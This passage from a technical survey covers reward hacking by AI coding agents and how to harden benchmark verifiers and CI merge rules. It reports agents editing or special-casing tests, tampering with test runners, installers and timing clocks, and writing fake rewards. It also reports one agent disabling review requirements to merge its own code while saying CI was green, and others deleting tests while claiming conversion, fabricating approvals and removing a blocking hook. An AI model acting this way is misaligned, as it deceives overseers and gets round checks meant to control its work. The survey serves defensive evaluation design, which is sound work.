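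SpecBench's "reward hacking gap" counts all unearned passes, whether or not the agent cheated. Under the criteria of Luo and colleagues, the compiler's lookup table is strong evidence of cheating, but a score of 35% is not.

### A perfect score without the requested library

A second test suite doesn't help if both suites test the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild an interactive table for web pages as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. They used GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A library displays nothing until a program uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that the agent built. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them as often as it liked and see each test's name and whether it passed, but it couldn't read the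 test code.

Agents without access to the tests wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. Of the 12 agents with access, 11 ran the tests, and all 11 scored 221 or 222. The task had explicitly asked for reusable parts, but in seven of those runs the agent built some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run produced no library.

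The researchers confirmed this by replacing parts of the libraries with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. 12 of the 29 column-resizing tests then failed in a Claude run whose page really used the library, but all 29 still passed in a GPT-5.5 run with the same total score.

Ma and colleagues don't regard this as reward hacking, because the tests were sound and the agents couldn't see the code, but it fits the definition used here. It is harder to judge whether the agents did it deliberately. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it did. But several agents finished by describing complete libraries that did not exist, and Ma and colleagues think those agents may not have noticed the difference between what they described and what they had built. The experiment had only one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen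 but not how common it is.

The remedy is to test the library itself. For the runs without test access, the researchers wrote their own demonstration page around each library. A verifier could routinely use its own page in the same way if the instruction fixed the names and inputs of the library's parts, but the agent would then have less freedom in designing the library.

### Restoring tests and making them read-only

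The basic fix for altered tests is to grade with a copy that the agent could not have changed. The builder stores the test files outside the agent's sandbox before the run. When the agent finishes, the verifier replaces the test files in the workspace with the stored ones. The stored copy must include any data files the tests read, because changing a file of expected outputs has the same effect as changing the test. The verifier should also require every test on a fixed list to run and pass, so that a skipped test counts as a failure.

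Making the tests read-only also blocks changes during the run, so the results the agent sees while working come from the same tests as the final grade. An agent with administrator rights can remove this protection, so the verifier should restore the tests anyway.

Zhong and colleagues tried read-only tests on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. They also restored any changed tests before scoring, so their result shows the combined effect of the two closures. Agents did about as well on the original, solvable tasks as they had with full access. The closures worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but special-casing and the equality trick still worked. They would have stopped none of the 55 violations that Ghosh recorded. Both closures are necessary and take little effort, but recent models have other ways to pass.

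Restoring the tests is also more dependable than checking whether they have changed. In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited a test, ran it and then put the original back, so comparing the files before and after would have found nothing. If the verifier always restores the tests, such an edit can't affect the grade.

### Tasks that require changes to tests

The main problem with these closures is that many honest tasks require the agent to edit tests. A change in what a function should do can make an old test wrong, and restoring that test would reject a correct solution. Some instructions ask for new tests, which would be deleted if the old files were restored. Before the run, the builder can decide who is responsible for each test and say so in the instruction.

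| Kind of test | Who may change it | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the agent's code | The builder | Restores the stored copy |
| Will be wrong once the task is done | The builder, before the run | Restores the updated copy |
| Requested in the instruction | The agent | Scores it separately and never uses it to grade that agent's code |
| Seems faulty to the agent | Nobody during the run | Passes the agent's report to a person |

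This rule takes more preparation because someone has to work out which tests the task will make obsolete. In a working repository, where nobody prepares the tests in advance, a second person can approve test changes instead.

The case in the last row also requires giving the agent a way to report a problem. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for human attention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

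Builders can also use SpecGuard to look for faulty tests before the run. One agent turns the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into the same formal language. The proof checker Lean then checks whether the two contradict each other. With GPT-5.6-Sol, SpecGuard found 57% of the altered SWE-bench tests and wrongly flagged 6% of the unaltered ones, at about 26 cents per task. On 22 real cases of faulty tests from GitHub, it found nine conflicts, missed one and reached no verdict on 12. A builder could use it to choose tests for human review, but a test isn't guaranteed to be right just because SpecGuard finds no conflict.

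### Held-out tests

Special-casing is much harder if the agent doesn't know what the tests expect. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, the success rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. This is partly due to the study's design, because passing these tasks required a wrong answer that an agent is unlikely to guess without seeing the tests. The result doesn't show that hidden tests would catch every incomplete solution to an ordinary task.

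Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original SWE-bench tasks. If the tests require a specific detail, such as the wording of an error message, the builder should include it in the instruction. Otherwise honest solutions will fail, as they did in the Pylint task. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold out others, as SpecBench does. This takes more work, because the builder has to write a second suite and should have a reference solution that passes both.

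Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap between its scores on visible and held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suites and left the held-out suites unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. It barely changed on several other tasks, probably because the combined features were simply hard to build.

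Held-out tests must also give the agent no feedback. Ma and colleagues hid the test code in their experiment, but the agents could keep adjusting their work until every test passed, and one ran the suite 114 times. A similar problem can arise when a developer repeatedly uses held-out scores to choose between attempts. Each choice favours attempts that do well on those particular tests, so the developer needs a fresh suite to evaluate the final result.

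### Changing the inputs each time

A held-out test suite loses its value once its contents leak. If a trusted solution can compute the expected outputs, the verifier can use new inputs for every grading, which makes a stored table of answers nearly useless.

If a submission is wrong on a fraction p of possible inputs, its chance of passing k independent random tests is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Suppose the verifier for the prime task draws 200 random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. There are 78,498 primes in that range, and the five-entry table marks only two of them as prime, so it is wrong on about 7.85% of inputs. Its chance of passing is 0.9215<sup>200</sup>, which is less than one in ten million.

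The same 200 tests have about a 97% chance of missing the faulty loop, because the range contains only 168 squares of primes. Random inputs catch memorised answers well but often miss rare mistakes, so the suite also needs cases such as 4, 9 and 25, chosen by someone who knows where such functions tend to go wrong.

The builder has to keep the trusted solution where the agent can't read it, and any error in that solution will make honest work fail. Scores may also vary slightly with the numbers drawn. Using the same new inputs for every agent in a comparison limits this, and recording them lets others repeat the grading. The method is harder to apply to tasks such as fixing a bug in a large project, where there may be no trusted program to produce the right answer for a new input.

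## Tampering with the test runner and the software it depends on

Restoring the original tests, hiding some of them and varying their inputs help only if the agent hasn't tampered with the software that runs the tests. It may be able to do so when it shares a machine with the verifier. In the prime task, the agent can leave the five checks untouched, write an incorrect `is_prime`, and still get the verifier to write a 1 by altering the program that reports which checks passed.

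The test runner is the program that finds the tests, executes them and prints the results. It depends on Python, installed packages and any settings files it finds in the project folder. The survey of the prime verifier showed that an agent with administrator rights can change all of these.

Some verifiers also download or install tools at grading time. If the agent has tampered with the installer, the verifier installs an altered tool. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker changes something that the target will later fetch and trust. Zeng and colleagues collected eight publicly reported attacks on terminal tasks as hints for their attacking models, and all eight replaced or interfered with software that the verifier runs. Four of them came from a single study at the University of California, Berkeley.

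### Eight benchmarks passed without solving a task

In April 2026, Hao Wang and four colleagues at Berkeley published *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*. All five also worked on the BenchJack audit, which appeared a month later and covered five of the same benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's exploit program scored 100% or close to it on six of eight benchmarks without solving any task. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up* lists the score for each benchmark and says that in most cases the program never called a language model. Its scores therefore measure only how weak the verifiers were.

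| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | What the verifier wrongly relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100% | Test results from a sandbox that the submitted code could change |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 100% | The same, plus a program in that sandbox that interprets the results |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 100% | Tools that it installed or ran on the agent's machine |
| FieldWorkArena | 890 | 100% | The existence of a reply, whatever the reply contained |
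| CAR-bench (hallucination tasks) | not given | 100% | A scoring path that skipped three of the four parts of the reward |
| WebArena | 812 | about 100% | Answer files that the agent's browser could open |
| GAIA | 165 | about 98% | Answers that anyone could download |
| OSWorld | 369 | 73% | The state of a machine that the agent controlled |

The three coding benchmarks all failed because the agent and the verifier shared a sandbox. In 82 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the verifier downloaded an installer at grading time, using programs the agent could have replaced. The other seven tasks used different installers, but the same approach worked on them. SWE-bench Pro used a separate program to interpret the test results, but it gave no protection because it ran in the same container.

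The article attributes OSWorld's lower score to partial isolation. That explanation now looks doubtful, because the BenchJack exploit passed every OSWorld task a month later. When an exploit scores low on a benchmark, the reason may only be that a better exploit exists.

Models do exploit weaknesses like those the study found in verifiers. Buntz notes METR's 2025 finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered grading code during evaluations.

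### Imitation packages and tools

In the SETA display task, a server needed a display to take browser screenshots at 1920×1080, 1280×720 and 800×600 pixels. Agents passed the task with empty packages, an imitation process or a fake tool, which shows how an agent can mislead a verifier that inspects the agent's own machine.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that checking that the tool is genuine would not be enough. A better verifier would start the display itself in a clean sandbox, using its own copy of the driver with the agent's configuration file, and take a screenshot at each resolution. The imitations would then have no effect, because the verifier would never use them.

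If the verifier supplies the driver, the task no longer tests whether the agent can install one. The builder could instead ask for an installation script and run it in the clean sandbox with a trusted package source, but that changes the instruction, which makes it a new task.

### A clock that the submitted code can change

Because KernelBench rewards faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs), its verifier needs a trustworthy clock as well as trustworthy tests. The reward is the speedup

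S = t<sub>ref</sub> / t<sub>sub</sub>

where t<sub>ref</sub> is the measured running time of the reference program and t<sub>sub</sub> that of the submission. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and an honest submission takes 5, S is 2. If the submission makes the clock report 0.01 milliseconds instead, S becomes 1,000. It can also leave its own time at 5 milliseconds and slow the reference to 1,000, which gives an S of 200.

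Both kinds of cheating work because the verifier runs the submission in the same process as its own timing code. Zhong and colleagues explain that the clock is an ordinary Python function, which the submitted code can replace. The basic tasks all use the same timing code, so one flaw affects all of them. On one task, an attacking model that could read the verifier slowed the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862x. A model that couldn't read the verifier didn't find this method in 49 attempts.

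A submission can still tamper with a verifier that runs in a different container, because the verifier has to execute the submission to time it. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured GPU time with a profiler in a separate process. This and a fresh sandbox stopped nearly all attacks by models that had not seen the verifier's code, but models that had seen it still often succeeded.

In a speed test on averaging a large array, the attacker first tampered with the saved reference results and later with the reference program. Repairs moved both out of its reach. The next submission returned correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during the speed measurement. The verifier then began checking every timed answer, but all the timed calls used the same input, so the attacker computed the correct answer once and returned it repeatedly. The last repair supplied a new input for every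 call. Each input takes up about 8 GiB, so the verifier has to create and delete them one at a time.

Claude Opus 5 still got past the final version by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU profiler didn't count it. Adding a measurement of total elapsed time, also taken from outside the process, would include that work, although it would be noisier for very short programs.

Timing defences can also reject honest work. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the final automatically repaired verifier stopped every attack in the test set but rejected every honest solution. One defence disabled the standard way of compiling custom GPU code, and another ran each trial in isolation, which broke solutions that used a GPU library directly. Removing these two defences raised the solve rate for honest attempts to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, and all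 the attacks still failed. The automated check had missed the damage because it tried only one reference solution, which didn't need the disabled feature. Testing timing defences on several honest solutions written in different ways could catch such problems.

### Grading in a fresh sandbox

The main closure for all these attacks is separation. For the prime task, the full procedure could look like this:

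1. Before the run, build an image (a stored copy of a sandbox's files) that contains Python, the grading program and the checks.
2. After the run, start a fresh sandbox from that image with no network connection.
3. Copy in `primes.py` and nothing else from the agent's sandbox.
4. For each input, start a separate process under an unprivileged account, which can't read the expected answers or write the reward. Give the process only `primes.py` and the number to test.
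5. Accept only True or False from that process, and compare it with the expected answer in the grading program.
6. Write a 1 only if a correct answer arrived for every input, and a 0 in all other cases.

Steps 1 to 3 discard any changes the agent made to the runner, the tools or the settings, along with any programs it left running. Steps 4 and 5 keep `primes.py` from interfering with the grading program. Step 6 stops the code from passing when the tests don't run.

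Builders of large task collections can automate the first part. Zeng and colleagues run the reference solution in a disposable sandbox and note which files it changes. They list these files, and any others the tests mention, in an initial output specification. They then build the verifier's sandbox from the original image, without the reference solution's changes, and check that a model can still solve the task.

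Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested a simpler version of this closure on machine-learning tasks. Agents could edit the evaluation script in their workspace, but the final score came from a clean copy outside it. Scripted attacks on the evaluation script succeeded in all 120 runs per model without the closure and in none with it. Attacks that read the test data during training still succeeded every time. Blocking access to that data stopped those attacks but not the ones on the evaluation script, so stopping both required both closures.

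In that experiment, separation raised median running time by 25% to 31% when agents worked on the tasks freely, but by only about 2% in control runs where the agent changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to agents running more evaluations, each with additional trusted checks. Both models were small by current standards, so the overhead may differ for today's agents.

Where separation isn't feasible, the checklist by Wang and colleagues recommends protecting the grading files with the operating system's file permissions. This works only if the agent lacks administrator rights.

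### How wide the output specification should be

An output specification that is too broad defeats the purpose of separating the verifier from the agent, because the verifier receives the agent's version of any tool, package folder or test file the specification includes.

This happened in a Terminal-Bench task to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Grading ran in a fresh container, but the list of files copied into it included the whole project folder, so the agent's tests could replace the genuine ones. The first fix reduced the list to the one file that needed repair and added tests from the verifier. Attackers then tampered with the comparison functions those tests used, which was possible because the submitted file still ran in the same process. Later fixes stopped the tests from depending on those functions and required every test to finish.

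The list can also be too narrow. Another task was to write a command-line program that classifies images. The first repair limited the list to the expected files, and all 11 stored honest solutions still passed. A new honest solution then failed because it used a helper file, `cli_tool.py`, that wasn't on the list. Adding it to the list fixed the problem without weakening the other checks.

A good rule is to list what the instruction asks for and leave out anything the verifier can supply itself. For larger projects, the builder can allow a source folder but exclude any tests, settings and compiled files inside it. Stating the permitted locations in the instruction helps honest agents avoid putting necessary code elsewhere.

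The breadth of the specification has a large effect on how often attacks succeed. Zeng and colleagues let an automated repairer change the verifier but not the original, broad specification. Claude Opus 5, which could see the full source code, still succeeded in 86.6% of attempts. When the repairer could also change the specification, the rate fell to 63.1%.

### Running submitted code without trusting it

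For compiled languages, the verifier should discard any finished program in the workspace and build a new one from the source code, because the existing program might not match that source. The build may run scripts that the agent wrote, so it should also run under an unprivileged account. Rebuilding makes grading slower and requires a larger image that contains all the build tools.

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a verifier that handles submitted Python code much as the procedure above does. The code runs in a restricted folder that contains only the Python interpreter and the submission. Only the administrator account can read the hidden test cases and the scoring program. Each case runs in its own process, which returns a single answer, so the verifier never mistakes text printed by the submission for a test result.

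This arrangement suits functions with simple inputs and outputs. It is harder to apply to existing projects because their tests usually import the code and examine complicated objects directly. Someone would have to rewrite those tests to communicate with the code from outside. That work may be worthwhile, because the remaining attacks on SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks were possible where submitted code could still affect the test program.

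A program that the agent leaves running could tamper with the verifier during grading. Ghosh's system prevents this by stopping all the agent's processes after each command, but this also ends the command session that some honest agents keep open throughout a task. Running the verifier in a fresh sandbox lets agents keep their sessions, because the old processes can't reach the verifier there.

### Fixing dependencies before grading

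The safest approach is to install all the verifier's dependencies (the packages and tools it needs to run) when building its image, and to block downloads during grading. Grading then runs no installer that the agent could subvert. The results are also easier to reproduce, since a new package version or a failed download can't change the score.

The builder should record the exact version and hash of every package. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. When someone rebuilds the image, the installer compares each package's hash with the recorded one and stops if they differ. Ghosh also uses hashes to check that test files, their data and the project's settings match the originals, and rejects any test settings files that the agent added.

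A hash check is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it. In a shared sandbox, an agent that can replace the installer can also bypass its checks or change the list of expected hashes. The builder should therefore run the check outside that sandbox. A passing check shows that a package is the one the builder chose, but not that the package is safe.

Fixed dependencies need maintenance. The builder has to make a new image to apply a security update, and should then rerun the reference solutions in case the update changed their results. An honest agent may also use a package that the verifier lacks. The instruction can list the available packages, or the builder can give both sandboxes access to the same fixed local collection.

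### Missing tests and missing rewards

FrontierSWE, one of the benchmarks in the BenchJack audit, ran the agent and then the verifier in the same sandbox and read the score from a file. The agent could write a winning score to that file in advance, and the score would stand if the grading script stopped early. Running the verifier in a fresh sandbox removes the agent's file, but the verifier must also give a score of zero when the script produces no valid result.

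A submission that ends the test program after the first test passes could appear to pass every test, unless the score is zero when fewer tests run than expected.

This rule wrongly rejects some submissions because of infrastructure failures. If the grading machine runs out of memory or loses power, the builder should repeat the grading with the same submission. Leaving the task out of the average would let an agent improve its score by crashing the verifier on tasks it couldn't solve.

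### Multi-step SWE as a worked example

*Multi-step SWE* combines most of these defenses. The benchmark has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. After every step, a separate container grades a copy of the workspace. The developers assumed that submitted code might be hostile, so they attacked early versions of their own verifiers and designed the final ones to block four shortcuts.

In an early version of a file-server task, a background process changed the reward to 1 after grading. The verifier now sends the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to. In a Java task, the submission included a fake test runner that reported every test as passing, so the verifier now loads its own runner first. In a third task, submitted code read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. Submitted code for that task now runs under an unprivileged account that can't open those files.

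*Memorising expected outputs.* One submission to BoringSSL, a cryptography library, stored its results and returned them when the same inputs recurred. The verifier measured a 194-fold speedup on one function, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call and uses different inputs to check correctness. Some other tasks rely on public test suites whose answers an agent might know, so their verifiers add modified tests with new answers.

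An agent can pass a test by calling an existing program that does the job. In one submission, the agent hid the official version of the requested program in a compressed file and unpacked it during the build. The verifier now searches every file the agent can write, including compressed ones, for the original project's code. Other verifiers check whether a submission hands work to another process. In 56 of the 69 tasks, the agent can connect only to its language model, so it can't download an existing solution. The other 13 allow public network access.

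Some submissions can pass checks without doing the work. In a web-page layout task, a program that always gave the most common value could have earned credit on many individual checks, so the verifier gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. In a task on upgrading a web application, a submission turned off warnings about outdated code instead of replacing the code. The verifier now records those warnings inside the running application, where the settings can't hide them. Each step also includes tests that the previous step's code fails, so leaving the code unchanged earns no credit.

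The developers tested each new check against the attack that prompted it and against the reference solutions. As with the BenchJack repairs, this is good evidence that the known attacks no longer work, but weaker evidence about attacks the developers didn't try.

Strict grading also makes a verifier's mistakes more serious. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step, and the median task has eight steps. If the verifiers wrongly rejected 1% of correct steps, an agent that did all eight correctly would still fail the task about 8% of the time, since 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.077. The developers reduce this risk by testing programs only through interfaces that the instruction describes, and by having experienced engineers compare each instruction with its verifier.

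### Outputs that mislead a protected verifier

Grading a submission in a separate sandbox doesn't show whether its output means what it appears to mean. In one SETA task, agents had to write a script that reports the health of disks. One submission ignored the diagnostic data and based its answers on file names such as `healthy_ssd` and `failing_hdd`. That script would give the same misleading answers in a fresh sandbox. The fix is to run the script on new data with neutral file names and compare its reports with independently computed ones.

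Writing a verifier that checks behaviour reliably can take several attempts. Another task asked for a program that shuts down other programs, first by request and then by force if they don't respond. The verifier checked for this by reading log messages, so the attacker's program wrote the expected messages. After a repair, the verifier watched the processes instead. The attacker then replaced the test program that ignored shutdown requests with one that shut down easily, and later used imitations of the test programs. The final verifier runs the submission under an unprivileged account and keeps the genuine test programs where the submission can't change them. Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in all three attacks after separation alone, but failed in all three against the final version. It also solved the task honestly in all three attempts. Three attempts on one task are too few to rule out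 another weakness.

A verifier cannot check some requirements by inspecting the final output. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task in which an agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside an ordinary container, the result looks the same as a simple deletion. Changing the output specification cannot fix this, so the builder needs either a sandbox that gives the verifier access to the underlying storage or a trustworthy record of what the agent did.

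Ghosh's system keeps such a record outside the agent's reach. It signs each command before the command runs, so later changes to the record are detectable, and it can log when the agent opens particular files. The verifier can then grade how the agent worked as well as the files it left. The builder still has to decide in advance which actions matter, and a file the system doesn't watch won't appear in the log.

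## Build pipelines and merge rules in a working repository

Most coding agents work in ordinary repositories, which hold a project's code, its tests and the files that control how the tests run. The verifier is the CI pipeline plus a review by a person or another model. The agent can often edit the files that define both the pipeline and the review, which a benchmark builder would not allow.

### How a change reaches the main branch

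Suppose `primes.py` belongs to a library that other programs use. The agent edits it on a branch, a separate copy of the project, and opens a pull request, which proposes merging that branch into the main one. The hosting platform, such as GitHub, runs the CI pipeline on the pull request and applies the team's merge rules. These rules typically require the pipeline to pass and someone other than the author to approve the change. In many projects a merge also starts an automatic release, so the merge may be the last chance to stop a bad change.

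| Part of the verifier | Location | How an agent could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline definition | Repository | Run fewer tests or ignore failures |
| Scripts and settings that the pipeline uses | Repository | Lower a threshold or exclude files |
| Tests | Repository | Delete, skip or loosen them |
| Hooks (checks that run before a commit, meaning a saved change) | Developer's machine | Switch them off |
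| Merge rules | Hosting platform | Change the settings, given administrator rights |
| Approvals | Hosting platform | Use a second account, or report an approval that nobody gave |

The first three parts are in the same branch as the code, so a change to the code can also weaken the checks it must pass. When a pull request triggers a pipeline, GitHub normally uses the pipeline file from that pull request. Suppose the pipeline tests the library on Linux and Windows, and the agent's `is_prime` fails only on Windows. If the agent also removes the Windows tests from the pipeline file, the remaining tests will pass. The merge rule usually requires only a passing check with a certain name, such as "tests", regardless of how many tests ran.

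### Maintenance that looks like cheating

Removing the Windows tests is right if the team has stopped supporting Windows. Teams also have good reasons to raise time limits, replace outdated tools or delete tests for features they have dropped. An honest edit and a dishonest one can produce identical files, so no program can distinguish them by checking only the file.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of real coding sessions at the research organisation Transluce, counts an edit to a faulty test as a repair if the test can still catch the faults it was meant to catch. Adding a missing field to the test's sample data is a repair, but deleting the check that failed is not.

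A user authorises a bypass by asking for a commit with the hooks switched off, but not by saying only "just get it done". Under these rules, telling the user about an unauthorised bypass doesn't excuse it. That is strict, but it suits a merge process, because disclosure protects the project only if somebody reads it before the merge.

### How often agents weaken review

Zhang and colleagues at Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and Transluce's own work, looking for two behaviours. *Overselling success* means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every "severe" verdict before deciding whether it should stand. A case was severe if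 the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a product.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's figure of around 2% therefore applies to the public sessions, and the rate across both sets is nearer 1%. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions with one must be higher, though the study doesn't give it.

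In one severe case, the main branch required an approving review and a passing check. The agent told the user "Both CI runs green. Merging now." It then removed both requirements through the platform's settings, merged its own work and restored them. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. No user had authorised any of this, and anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have seen both requirements in place.

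In one case of overselling, a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent couldn't get one test to work and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but told the user that the tests had been converted.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents often justified skipping tests by calling the failures old or unrelated to their change, and that they seldom checked whether this was true. A pipeline can partly check such claims by running the same tests on the main branch without the change. If a test already fails there, that supports the agent's claim. This requires a second test run, which the team can limit to the tests that failed.

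### What users report

The Reward Hacking in the Wild project collects complaints about AI agents from GitHub issues and discussion sites. A language model sorted the 3,607 published reports into categories, and a report can have more than one label. The model labelled 217 reports (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. Overeagerness was by far the largest named category, with 1,566 reports (43.4%). The project's essay, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, calls the whole collection reward hacking, a much broader use of the term than the project's own labels support.

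Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a loosened test. They also can't report tampering they never noticed, and successful tampering produces a passing result. So the 1.2% is probably too low as a share of all misbehaviour. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* notes that nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, so the figure can't serve as a rate per session either. The Transluce figures are a better guide to frequency, and the collection is more useful as a source of cases for testing a merge process.

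### Shortcuts that the team has already accepted

A repository also contains earlier work, which an agent may take as a guide to what the team allows. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this at Harvard Business School with 17 experiments on ImpossibleBench problems. Each problem had one wrong test, and the instructions forbade special-casing.

In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked in rounds. From the second round on, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code. An automatic label marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All of these agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

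The record in that comparison came from live teammates, so cheats appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy, which could explain part of the gap. Other experiments controlled what the agents saw.

| What Vaid added | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat | GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat | GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat | GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
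| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| A teammate's warning about an unlabelled cheat | GPT-5.6-luna | 64% | 21% |

The effect is large even in the controlled comparisons, but not every model shows it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents cheated even without a bad example to follow. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. Many teams give their agents much the same message when they ask for a green pipeline.

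Cheats spread even when a reviewer caught them. A reviewer model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that cheats spread because the label signals permission and the code supplies a working method. A rejection removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method.

In a separate experiment, warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Among agents that were warned, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted. But a team can't count on agents to give such warnings. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 332 of 420 agents read a message from a scripted rule-breaking teammate, but agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything in the chat. Agents that disapproved told the user in their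 final report.

### A test that found no copying

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect under conditions closer to ordinary development, with one agent, one repository and a failing test. The repository was a tiny shopping library made for the purpose. Two tests of its tax function were consistent with a rate of 15%, but a third expected 116 for an input of 100, where 15% gives 115. Some copies of the repository already contained a special case for a different input, with a comment saying the team had approved it.

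No agent special-cased the faulty test in 200 runs of Claude Code, but none removed the old special case in the 80 runs where it was still in the agent's code. Zero copies in 80 runs is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 4% on this task, since (1 − 0.037)<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.05. Even 4% is far below Vaid's 94%.

The models are one difference. Mawer used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the only Claude model in Vaid's experiments didn't cheat either. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of the impossible one-off tasks in Ghosh's tests, all by special-casing.

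The examples the agents saw also differed. Vaid's agents saw code that passed the test they were stuck on and was labelled as accepted. Mawer's agents saw an old shortcut for another input and had to infer from a comment or the project's history that such shortcuts were allowed. The tax error was also easy to recognise, since the project's documentation gave the 15% rate. Mawer considers the acceptance rule the most important factor, arguing that agents cheat when passing the tests is all that counts.

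We still don't know how far shortcuts spread in a large production repository, because neither experiment used one. Both experiments support the same two precautions. A team should mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agent couldn't see, as Vaid recommends. The team should also find and remove old special cases itself, because agents may leave them in place.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

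The strongest protection is to prevent the agent from deciding what gets merged. The agent gets its own account, which can push to its own branches and open pull requests but can't merge, approve or change settings. This would have stopped the agent that switched off the review requirement. It fails if the agent runs under a developer's account, because the platform can't distinguish the agent from the developer. Some merge rules also exempt administrators unless the team turns that exemption off.

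Pipeline files need named owners. GitHub lets a team list the people responsible for particular files, and a merge rule can require one of them to approve any change. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't change who must approve it. The protected files should include the pipeline definition, the scripts and settings it uses, and the list of owners. An access token also needs a separate permission to change pipeline files on GitHub, and most agents can do without it.

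A stricter arrangement keeps the required checks in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. GitHub's organisation-wide rules can require a pipeline from such a repository to pass before a merge. The grading scripts have to be in that repository too, or the protected pipeline will run the agent's versions. The pipeline also has to run the proposed code without access to passwords or release keys, since that code is untrusted.

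Even a protected pipeline can pass without running every required job. When a condition causes a job to be skipped, GitHub reports the job as successful, and a rule that requires the job will accept that result. A final job that always runs can prevent this by failing unless every expected job ran and passed.

Tests are harder to lock, because most legitimate changes to a program also change its tests. The pipeline can run the main branch's tests against the new code, much as a benchmark restores its stored tests. If they all pass and the change adds tests without altering existing ones, it can go ahead without special approval. If the change edits, skips or deletes an existing test, an owner has to approve that edit separately. The owner's approval is required even when the old tests pass, because an agent could otherwise remove a test in one change and break the feature it covered in a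 later one.

The CI service should do the last test run before the merge, on the exact version that will enter the main branch. An agent's statement that the tests passed is not evidence, nor is an approval it wrote into a file. In some Transluce sessions, agents fabricated approvals or filled in logs that only independent agents were supposed to write. On GitHub, any account or program that can write to a repository can report a check as passed, so the merge rule should accept the result only from the CI service.

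Hooks on the developer's machine can give the agent early feedback, and *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* recommends one that blocks edits to test files. But local hooks can't replace checks on the platform, because an agent can disable them. In one Transluce session, a hook stopped an agent from making changes it wasn't supposed to make, and the agent deleted the hook's trigger.

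### The cost in review time

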